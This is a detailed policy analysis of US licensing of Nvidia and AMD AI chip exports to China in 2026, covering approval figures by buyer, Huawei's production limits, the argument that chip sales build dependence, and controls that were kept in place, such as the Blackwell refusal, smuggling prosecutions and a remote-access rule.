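On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the licensing records. In *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), the committee called this the most detailed disclosure in the act's history. According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to Chinese companies, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications by May 11, 2026.

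The table shows some of the largest and best-known buyers. It combines the figures for subsidiaries and their parent companies from EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

| Buyer | Main business | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Messaging and games | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | Social media, including Douyin | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
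| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | 75,000 | 0 | 75,000 |
| DiDi | Ride-hailing | 0 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | Short videos | 0 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Internet search | 43,000 | 0 | 43,000 |
| BYD | Cars | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |

These are large quantities. Even if every approved chip were the weaker H200, they would have a combined TPP of 13.9 billion:

879,868 × 15,832 ≈ 13.9 billion

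That is 6.6 times what the Commerce Department approved for G42 in November 2025, and almost 18 times the three-year cap that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for a country such as India. A single allotment of 75,000 H200s could train a model that requires 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days, under the same assumptions as the earlier H100 example.

The figure 75,000 appears seven times in the Nvidia and AMD columns, which suggests officials applied a standard maximum for each buyer and supplier. A ride-hailing company and one of China's largest cloud providers got the same amount, although a cloud provider can rent its chips to thousands of outsiders. Officials may well have examined each buyer before deciding whether to approve anything, but they don't seem to have based the quantities on how much risk each one posed.

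AMD's four approvals in the table add up to 300,000 chips. Under the volume limit, AMD could export that many only after delivering the equivalent of 600,000 MI325Xs to American users.

BIS's tables list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped", and an approval sets only the maximum a company may sell, so none of this shows that the chips arrived.

### Buyers with suspected military ties

The Defense Department publishes a list of companies it considers part of China's military-industrial system. The list mainly restricts the department's purchasing and doesn't bar exports. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the 2026 edition, and together they received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total.

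Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, so officials knew it was listed when they approved its chip purchases. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were added later. According to Inquisitr, Bloomberg Law reported that some buyers were added only after BIS had cleared their licenses, and these three are the likely candidates.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that Chinese military companies had received more than 30% of the chips, and doubted that the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review. The timing weakens that argument somewhat. The share falls to 17% if only Tencent is counted. McGuire also referred to chips sent to China, but the records show only approvals.

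Tencent's approvals are still hard to reconcile with a strict view of military risk. The Defense Department, which reviews license applications, had publicly linked Tencent to China's military before the government approved 150,000 chips for the company. Defense may have accepted the sales with conditions, missed its deadline to object, or been overruled. The published totals don't show which happened.

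According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Because the ratings were all the same, they did little to help officials tell safe buyers from dangerous ones. As sellers, the companies also had an obvious interest in rating the risk low.

Some of Nvidia's applications also named Maginfra and New Matrix, two companies that Mast called "fake" and suspected of being fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had reported that they had empty offices and ties to sanctioned companies. Neither company replied to CNBC's requests for comment. Mast said it would be a tremendous concern if BIS had approved sales to them. The presence of these companies in an application reflects more on Nvidia's checks than on the government's.

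### Does approving a quarter show a serious review?

BIS had approved 25.5% of the requested chips by May. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, took this as a sign that officials weren't approving everything "willy nilly". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, looked at the same records and thought the bureau had approved licenses "with little scrutiny".

The low approval rate is evidence against the theory that officials cared only about revenue, because they would then have had little reason to leave about 2.6 million chips off the licenses. Even at the H20's implied price of $15,300, those chips would have sold for about $39 billion and brought the Treasury almost $10 billion. Something else held the total down, possibly concern about China's computing power, the need to protect American supply, or an expectation that Beijing would block the imports anyway.

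The gap between the number of chips requested and the number approved is weaker evidence that officials examined the risks of particular buyers, because the number requested is a poor baseline. BIS requires a purchase order with each application for AI chips, but the order may be conditional on approval, according to a copy of the export regulations published by CustomsMobile. A Chinese company could therefore order far more than it needed at little risk, and had good reason to do so if it expected officials to cut its request. In December 2025 Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent, about one-sixth of the number requested.

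The cuts fit a concern about China catching up in total computing power much better than a concern about Tencent helping China's army. Approving a sixth of the order makes sense if the aim is to limit total computing power. But 75,000 chips are enough for many military uses, so a cautious official worried about the army would reject the application. Limiting China's computing power is still a security aim, but officials could pursue it by applying a standard limit, without investigating anyone.

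Officials also may not have refused all of the missing chips. The records stop on May 11, and officials could have approved more afterward. In July, Li reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) that the group of licensed buyers was growing.

Approval rates depend heavily on how they are measured. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that between 2018 and 2023, BIS reviewed 3,934 applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List and approved 67% of them, but only 38% by value. Critics at the time could cite the first figure, and BIS the second. Officials had almost never approved H200-class chips before, so the 25.5% approval rate for them may not indicate stricter licensing, even though it is lower than both earlier rates.

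The BIS spokesperson defended the January rule by saying it imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements", according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The rule did impose significantly more requirements than ordinary case-by-case review, but it was much less strict than the presumption of denial it replaced.

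### Kessler's reported pressure on staff

The Information reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Kessler had pressed his staff in recent months to speed up approvals of H200 sales, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said that he had told staff in some cases to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

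The second claim matters more, because a manager can reasonably tell staff to work faster. It is also less well sourced, resting on two unnamed people and no published document. Knowing which departments objected, how many licenses they objected to, and whether they appealed would help in judging it. The chair of the Operating Committee can lawfully approve a sale over an objection, but that stage exists so that someone weighs the arguments, and an order from Kessler would defeat much of that purpose.

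BIS's public statements that week mainly addressed the release of the records. A spokesperson told CNBC that licensing decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies". This could be true even if Kessler overruled every agency consulted, so it doesn't rebut the allegation.

Nvidia's account does not suggest a rush. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, said the review and licensing had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Both accounts may be right, because six months is several times BIS's earlier average for all applications, and an official who found that too slow might well have pressured staff. The timing is also a reason to be careful about combining the leak with the committee's records. In November, "recent months" probably meant the summer and fall, whereas the 879,868 approvals all came by May 11.

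If the report is right, officials in other departments saw a danger in some sales and Kessler approved them anyway. That doesn't show that he did so for commercial reasons. Trump had already announced that China could have the H200, and Kessler, a political appointee, may have seen the objections as an attempt to reopen that decision. In that case the motive that matters is Trump's, and his stated reasons were benefits to jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers.

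### Beijing's restraint and Nvidia's halt

The approvals produced almost no sales for months. On January 13, the day BIS posted its rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that White House adviser David Sacks had described China as "rejecting" the chip. Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported that by May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Nvidia had delivered none.

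Kessler told a House committee on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His description covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

The Chinese government was the main obstacle to sales, as it had been with the H20. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, said sales were limited because China had not authorized imports. Stanciuc reported that H200s were piling up in Hong Kong in November while Chinese officials withheld approvals. The chip's quality probably doesn't explain the delay, because Chinese companies had supported requests for more than three million H200s and MI325Xs.

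Sales eventually picked up. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200s and related chips in China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 40 times the total it earned under the H20 licenses of August 2025. If the tariff applied to the full value of those sales, the government collected about $600 million, compared with the roughly $9 million that a 15% share of the H20 sales would have produced.

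If an H200 costs at least as much as an H20, the $2.4 billion in revenue represents at most about 157,000 H200s, fewer than the 272,000 that BIS approved for just five of Nvidia's customers. Some of the chips Nvidia sold may have been among those waiting in Hong Kong, so the revenue doesn't show how many were running in Chinese data centers.

On November 17, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, who was interim chief executive during Jensen Huang's brief absence, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Nvidia also left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

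Nvidia still had the licenses it had lobbied hard to get. Beijing's import restraint and the growing congressional inquiries into Nvidia's business in China are both likely reasons for the halt. A new US restriction on the H200 is not a good explanation, because the rule BIS had issued a day earlier dealt with remote access to chips in other countries. On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further limits.

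## The argument that selling chips protects American security

Trump mostly cited economic benefits when he approved the H200, but Nvidia and several officials also argue that selling chips to China makes the United States safer. If they are right, the government can take the money without giving up much security. The argument depends on claims about Chinese buyers, Huawei's factories and programmers' habits, and by late 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence on all of them.

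### The case for selling

Developers program Nvidia's AI chips with the company's own software tools, called CUDA. Chinese developers who use these chips write code for CUDA and find its bugs, which makes Nvidia's next chip the easiest one for them to adopt. Their purchases also help pay for American research. Huawei loses revenue it could have spent on its Ascend chips, and users who would have found bugs in its software. If Washington blocks the sales, those customers help Huawei catch up, and Huawei can then compete with Nvidia around the world. The United States also loses leverage, because it can no longer threaten to cut off China's supply of American chips.

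In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang again argued that the country is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He added that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. David Sacks, as White House adviser, judged export controls by their effect on market share. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, while holding back Nvidia's best chips.

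The administration included a version of this reasoning in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), but mainly for allies. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Commerce Department was to arrange sales of chips, models and software to countries that joined "America's AI alliance" and met US security requirements. The plan also called for stronger enforcement of controls on computing power. An executive order issued the same month as the plan, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), aimed to spread American AI worldwide to "strengthen relationships with our allies". Both documents support the Gulf deals, but neither makes a case for selling stronger chips to China.

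To apply the same reasoning to a rival, its supporters need four premises:

- Chinese companies would stay dependent on American chips if Washington let them buy.
- Huawei lacks customers more than it lacks manufacturing capacity.
- Developers find it hard to switch from one chipmaker's software to another's.
- American market share in China matters more than the computing power China gains.

The claim about research funding is easier to check, and it was weak by 2026, because Nvidia could evidently afford its research without selling H200s to China. Its revenue in the quarter that ended in July was $96.2 billion, up 106% in a year, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of its data-center revenue.

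### Would Chinese buyers stay dependent?

Chinese companies want the chips, as their orders for the H20 and H200 show, but Beijing decides whether they may import them. It discouraged H20 purchases and withheld approvals for the H200. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposed the H200 sales, predicted that Beijing would use procurement mandates to keep up demand for domestic chips whatever the US did. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, June 2026) reported that Huawei and its domestic rival Cambricon were set to dominate the market as Beijing pushed for self-reliance.

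Beijing's restraint might just be a bargaining tactic. McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that China refused the H20 to get permission for something better. That was plausible in December 2025, and the H200 offer arguably showed that the tactic worked. But Beijing then held back the H200 for months as well, perhaps because it was waiting for a Blackwell chip. Even so, a government that can wait that long for computing power isn't acting as though it depends on the seller.

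Washington has also given Chinese buyers good reason not to rely on US supply by restricting the A100 in 2022, the A800 in 2023 and the H20 in 2025. As Huxiu points out, one supply license isn't enough for a company planning several years of data-center construction. Supporters of sales can fairly blame the controls for this, but reopening sales under licenses doesn't restore buyers' confidence. Beijing has a reason to build an alternative as long as Washington can cut off the supply. A promise never to do so might reassure buyers, but it would give up the leverage that dependence was meant to provide.

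People in China disagree about whether to buy American chips. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, those in favor argue that China needs the most advanced GPUs to speed up its AI progress and would fall well behind the United States without them. American opponents of the sales make the same prediction.

The first premise is therefore true of many Chinese companies but doubtful for China as a country. Alibaba or Tencent would probably buy Nvidia's chips for years if the choice were theirs, but the Chinese government has intervened.

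### Is Huawei short of customers or short of chips?

Huawei had more customers in 2026 than it could supply. Its Ascend 910C had sold out by August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). In September, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the shortage at home had stopped the company's expansion abroad. According to Huxiu, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, urged suppliers to work faster and make more. Price quotes for one new Ascend product rose 20% to 50% in two months, mainly because memory had become more expensive. An increase that large would have been hard to pass on to customers if demand had been weak.

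The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. It calculated the 2026 figure by adding up how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
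|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably made in China |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei also needs better factories, because US and allied controls on chipmaking equipment limit its manufacturer, SMIC, to about half the transistor density that TSMC achieves for Nvidia. Extra orders would not fix either problem quickly.

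Counting chips also overstates Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, because each Huawei chip has less computing power. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their TPP by the H100's. By this measure, Huawei's output in 2026 is about 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's is about 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch's range, that figure is at most 6%.

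In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia holds about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units on the buildings in satellite images and used the units' size and type to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and so how much power the computers inside could use. To convert that power into a number of chips, they worked out which chips Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened.

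Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centers, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. It accounted for about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. A single order of 75,000 H200s, the standard maximum that US officials approved per buyer and supplier, would nearly match the site's present capacity.

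Supporters of sales have a better argument about the long run. Revenue from a protected home market could help Huawei and its suppliers expand, and critics of sales have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025, the Commerce Department put China's output for the year at 200,000 AI chips, and McGuire used 400,000 as a middle estimate for Huawei alone. Epoch's later figure is twice McGuire's. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would be a lot of computing power even if Nvidia made far more.

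But it is unclear how much American sales would slow that growth. China subsidizes its chipmakers, and Huawei can already sell everything it makes, so American chips add to China's supply without replacing Huawei's. Nvidia would take revenue from Huawei only if it sold so many chips that Huawei could not sell all its Ascend chips or had to lower their price.

### How hard is it to leave Nvidia's software?

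This is the best-supported premise. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, is years behind. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

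Habits are changing, though, and faster for running models than for training them. DeepSeek has released tools that let programmers use the same interface for Nvidia and Ascend chips, so they don't have to rewrite their code. A reader commenting on the newsletter ChinaTalk said that DeepSeek's V4 model ran on Ascend chips from the first day and that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent placed bulk orders within weeks. One reader's comment is weak evidence, but Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also found Chinese chips running popular models and starting to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible.

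Epoch AI describes how export controls could speed up improvements to Huawei's software. Developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips run more of their work on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei learns from their complaints what to fix. Better software then attracts more developers. Nvidia's CUDA software improved in much the same way. Nvidia has warned investors, with some justification, that its difficulties in China are helping competitors gain customers and developers there.

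It is less certain how much H200 sales would help prevent this, because many Chinese developers already use American chips without buying them legally. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion article, cites estimates that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI computing power and chips rented abroad supply about a quarter. Developers who use these chips are already using CUDA. And if software habits are as strong as Nvidia believes, Huawei will find it hard to win over developers outside China, so the global threat is less urgent.

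### Market share or computing power?

The last premise is a value judgment, because a chip sold to China supports Nvidia's software but also trains and runs Chinese models for years. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis, the number of chips China gets matters more than whether it gets any. Developers use chips for experiments as well as for training and serving models, and OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research. Better products then bring in revenue to buy more chips, so an advantage grows over time.

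Market share matters most in countries that could choose either American or Chinese technology, which were the ones Sacks worried about. Selling chips to China could reduce the American share in those countries. Huawei gave up its overseas rollout because Chinese customers wanted all its chips. If those customers got H200s, Huawei would have more Ascends left to sell in Malaysia or Brazil. McGuire warned of this, and added that Chinese cloud companies might also start building data centers abroad. Maximizing American market share worldwide could therefore mean selling fewer chips to China.

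### How much would sales change the gap?

The Institute for Progress made the most detailed estimate before the H200 approval. It modeled nine export scenarios and compared the AI computing power that each country would gain from chips made in 2026. It assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as in its earlier study of Blackwell exports, and that a dollar spent on H200s would buy 70% as much training performance. It allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and some smuggled Blackwells. The results depend on how much American companies use 4-bit arithmetic, a fast, imprecise mode that Blackwell chips support and the H200 doesn't.

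| Arithmetic used | US advantage with no exports or smuggling | US advantage with unlimited H200 sales |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 21 times | 1.3 to 4.0 times |
| 4-bit | 49 times | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

The institute's summary gives 1.2 as the lowest figure. The range for unlimited sales is wide mainly because nobody knew how many chips China would buy.

McGuire used a simpler method, multiplying the TPP of each company's chips by the number it was likely to make. He assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips in 2026, and that Huawei would make one million in a middle case and two million in a high case. The high case would give Huawei about 4% of Nvidia's computing power. Selling China three million H200s would use about 9% of Nvidia's output and give China more computing power than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029. In the high case, for every 100 units of computing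 power that Nvidia made, China would have 13 instead of 4, and everyone else would have 91 instead of 100. Their advantage over China would fall from 25 to 1 to about 7 to 1.

Both estimates are based on much larger sales than Nvidia has made. The next table uses Epoch's production figures for 2026 and the sales and approvals known by November, and counts each exported chip as one H100.

| Scenario for 2026 | Huawei's output plus US chips (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia's remaining output per unit |
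|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips alone | 0.88 million | 26 |
| Plus the most H200s that Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales could represent | 1.04 million | 22 |
| Plus every chip that officials approved by May | 1.76 million | 13 |
| Plus three million H200s | 3.88 million | 5 |

The calculation leaves out smuggled and rented chips, other chipmakers' products, and everything installed before 2026. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) put the American advantage at only about 9 to 1, probably because he used a broader measure. The comparison still shows that the approvals alone would have roughly doubled what Huawei could supply in a year, but the actual sales changed the ratio fairly little.

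For the H20, the answer depends on whether one measures calculation speed or memory bandwidth. Sales of 1.5 million H20s, the number in the August 2025 estimate, would have equaled about 224,000 H100s in calculation speed but 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. That bandwidth is about six times the total for the chips Huawei could ship in 2026 using only Chinese HBM.

### What Nvidia can answer

Nvidia's supporters can use the same figures. A ratio of 13 to 1 would satisfy Huang's condition that America have more advanced chips than any other country. They might argue that, with a lead that safe, the United States can risk selling some chips and keep a foothold in a huge market. Huawei's chairman now believes, based on the company's own data, that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in China, as Nvidia warned would happen.

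Sales on that scale would do little to keep China dependent on American chips, however. Chinese developers would still be short of chips after buying a few hundred thousand H200s, so Huawei would still sell all the Ascends it could make, and developers would keep learning to use them. Nvidia would have to sell millions of chips a year to keep most of the Chinese market, which would remove much of the American lead. The estimates don't rule out a level of sales that would slow Huawei more than it helped Chinese AI developers, but no one has identified one.

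The argument is stronger if American controls will eventually fail anyway. If China will have all the computing power it needs by 2030, delaying it by a few years may not be worth losing the Chinese market. People who expect AI to become much more powerful before then will value the delay more. The disagreement is partly about how fast AI will advance, which can't be determined from Huawei's production figures.

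### Sincere, convenient or correct

Nvidia makes money if officials accept this argument, which is a good reason to check it but not evidence that it is false. Huang could believe the argument and be wrong about Huawei, or he could care only about sales and happen to be right. The production figures help test whether he is right, but they are almost no evidence of what he believes.

Supporters of chip controls can also have a commercial interest in their position. Anthropic argues that democracies could have a commanding lead in AI by 2028 if governments tighten controls on chips for Chinese developers. Those developers compete with Anthropic, so the conclusion suits its business, but it may still be correct.

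Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits for years at the expense of the country's security, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Huang said at the same hearing that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough. He had once been certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China and that China wasn't using American chips to train its weapons, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. He had a commercial reason to be certain, and his word on such facts now deserves less weight. But the case for dependence doesn't rely on his word, because others can check Huawei's output and Beijing's actions.

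The administration's actions are better evidence of its motives, and its 25% charge on the H200 fits the dependence argument poorly. An official who wanted Chinese developers to depend on American chips would try to make those chips cheap and plentiful. The charge makes them more expensive or less profitable to sell, which helps Huawei compete.

Officials also stretched the argument. In July 2025, Lutnick used it to defend selling the H20, which he described as Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Five months later, Trump approved a chip up to 6.7 times as fast for training, although the best Chinese chips hadn't improved nearly that much. The same reasoning could also justify selling Blackwell chips, which would attract developers even more. Six months before the approval, Lutnick's department had estimated that China could make only 200,000 AI chips a year, which makes it harder to believe that officials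 suddenly feared Huawei. The estimate was probably too low, and officials may have learned that by December, but they never published a new one.

### Why the argument doesn't answer the safety rationale

Even if every premise were true, the argument would address only the security rationale. It is about which country supplies the chips and which country leads. The safety rationale is about how many organizations can build or obtain very capable AI, and how well they protect and control it. If selling H200s kept ten Chinese developers buying from Nvidia, ten more developers would have the means to train dangerous models. Someone worried about misuse, stolen models or loss of control would object to that, whatever brand of chip the developers used.

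Huang also defends open models, which anyone can download, partly because researchers can examine them and improve their safety. That is a real benefit, but releasing models openly conflicts directly with keeping the most capable AI in few hands, and a larger American market share doesn't resolve that conflict.

The size of the lead also matters for safety. Parrack argues that the United States has a large enough advantage in computing power to slow the development of the most advanced AI. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. Large chip sales to China would shrink the US lead and make a slowdown riskier. Washington would find it harder to wait for a safety problem to be solved if it believed China was close behind.

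A defender could answer that selling American chips gives Washington a way to demand precautions from foreign developers, which it couldn't do if they used Huawei's Ascend chips. The AI Diffusion Rule did roughly this by setting standards for guards, networks and model weights. But this argument supports selling under strict safety conditions, and the H200 rule sets no standard for testing or controlling the models that Chinese companies train.

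## Controls that were kept or tightened

The Trump administration kept refusing to license Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips for sale to China, prosecuted smugglers, and in November 2026 restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. These decisions are evidence against a purely commercial motive, though some cost American sellers very little.

### The Blackwell chip that China didn't get

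Nvidia planned a reduced Blackwell chip for China, the B30A. Reuters reported in August 2025 that it would have one die where the full B300 has two, and therefore half the computing power. The B300 is the processor in the GB300 and has a TPP of about 60,000, so the B30A would have about:

60,000 ÷ 2 = 30,000

The B30A's total processing performance (TPP) is 12.7 times the H20's and 1.9 times the H200's. It is 43% above the ceiling that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review, so an application to sell the B30A in China would still face a presumption of denial.

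In August 2025, Trump suggested that he might allow the sale to China of a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30% to 50%. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick all opposed such a sale before Trump met Xi Jinping that October. In December, Trump excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, from the H200 deal.

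Nobody knows how many B30As China would have bought. Jensen Huang valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion. If the B30A had won a fifth of that, a 25% government share of sales, like the one on the H200, would have brought in $2.5 billion. Officials who mainly wanted revenue would have had good reason to allow the sales.

The refusal cost Nvidia less than those figures suggest. It was selling all the Blackwell chips it could produce, so each one it didn't send to China probably went to another customer. The government did give up revenue, because most chips for American use are exempt from the tariff it charges on chips bound for China.

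Withholding Blackwell also gave the administration something to offer in the next round of trade talks. Until someone offered enough in return, officials would have refused to sell the chip whether they were saving it for bargaining or thought it too dangerous to sell. More than a year later, the administration still hadn't traded it away, which makes the security explanation more likely but doesn't rule out the bargaining one.

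Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the limit in November 2026 as Trump's clear instruction that China should not get "any Nvidia chips above H100s". That matches the policy if chips are compared by total processing performance (TPP), but not if they are compared by memory bandwidth, which is 43% higher on the H200 than on the H100.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

The administration also acted against Huawei's chips, beginning with the May 2025 guidance that warned companies about using them. It later tightened a rule for chip factories that BIS had issued in January 2025, in response to TechInsights, a research firm, finding silicon made by TSMC in one of Huawei's Ascend processors in 2024. Under the January 2025 rule, a factory must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives factories and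 packaging companies fewer ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster.

This control makes it harder for a Chinese designer to get an AI chip made abroad under another name. Most of the lost orders would have gone to Asian factories and packaging firms. Nvidia loses nothing and may gain if Huawei has fewer chips to sell.

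Action against Huawei's Ascend chips is weak evidence about motive, because a government would want Huawei to make fewer chips whether it was worried about China's military or trying to help Nvidia. It is, however, some evidence against the claim that Washington had stopped caring about China's computing power.

### Smuggling cases

On December 8, 2025, the day Trump approved the H200 for China, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network in Texas. The company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said the two had used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The US attorney in charge described such chips as integral to modern military applications.

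In a smaller Florida case, announced that November, prosecutors alleged that four defendants had sent 400 A100s to China and received almost $3.9 million from there. Agents stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

The Texas defendants dealt in $160 million worth of chips, which would be about 5,300 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. That is about 7% of the 75,000 Nvidia chips that BIS later approved for Tencent alone.

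A licensed sale has a named buyer, promises about military use and, for the H200, a laboratory test, and the government can stop approving more sales. Smuggled chips have none of these safeguards, so it is consistent to prosecute smuggling while permitting licensed sales. It is still hard to argue that an H200 is a military danger when smuggled but a minor risk in the data center of a company on the Pentagon's list.

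Enforcement costs Nvidia sales, because smugglers buy its chips too. But once the government collects 25% of legal sales, it also has a financial reason to stop smuggling, which brings it no revenue. The Texas case is better evidence of a security motive than a case about later conduct would be, because the conduct ended before the government began collecting a share of sales.

The scandal over Nvidia's business in Asia led to more enforcement. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that by the end of November 2026, federal investigators were examining whether companies had unlawfully rerouted chips, and the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms.

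### The rule on remote use

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a Blackwell chip could often rent one in another country. BIS filed a remote-access rule on November 16 and put it into force three days later. The rule addresses these rentals by restricting what sellers may ship to the data centers involved.

Suppose a data center in Japan rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer. Their combined TPP is:

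1,000 × 15,832 = 15.8 million

The total is above the limit of 12 million, so anyone who knows about the arrangement needs a license to send the data center more restricted chips, including chips for its Japanese customers. If the data center rented out only 700 chips, the total would be 11.1 million and the rule would not apply. Splitting the 1,000 chips between two buildings would not avoid the rule if the operator ran them as one linked system, because BIS counts linked sites together.

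Under the rule, a data center that has only European customers when its chips arrive still needs a license to take on a large Chinese customer later. The requirement also covers restricted American chips built into foreign-made servers. Data centers that already served such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

Operators therefore have a strong reason to drop Chinese customers or keep them in separate facilities, since they can look for new tenants but would have little future without Nvidia chips. The effect on Nvidia is harder to predict. By one estimate, rented chips abroad supply about a quarter of China's AI computing power, so the demand at stake is large. But while chips are scarce, other customers would probably take much of the capacity, and operators who built data centers around Chinese tenants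 would lose more than Nvidia would.

Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS made "contestable assertions" about whether earlier deals with Chinese remote users were legal. If BIS acts on those assertions, operators could be penalized for deals they thought were lawful.

#### What prompted it

The timing of the rule suggests a political motive. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it on a Sunday, three days after Huang resigned over an alleged espionage scandal at Nvidia. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that linked the rule to greater scrutiny of chip exports after the scandal.

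Officials had been planning a measure of this kind for months, and they could not have drafted a rule on linked data centers and chip factories in three days. The scandal probably determined when the rule appeared and who took credit for it. The Treasury and the National Security Council, which wrote the rule, had also been arguing with Commerce over chip exports before the scandal became public.

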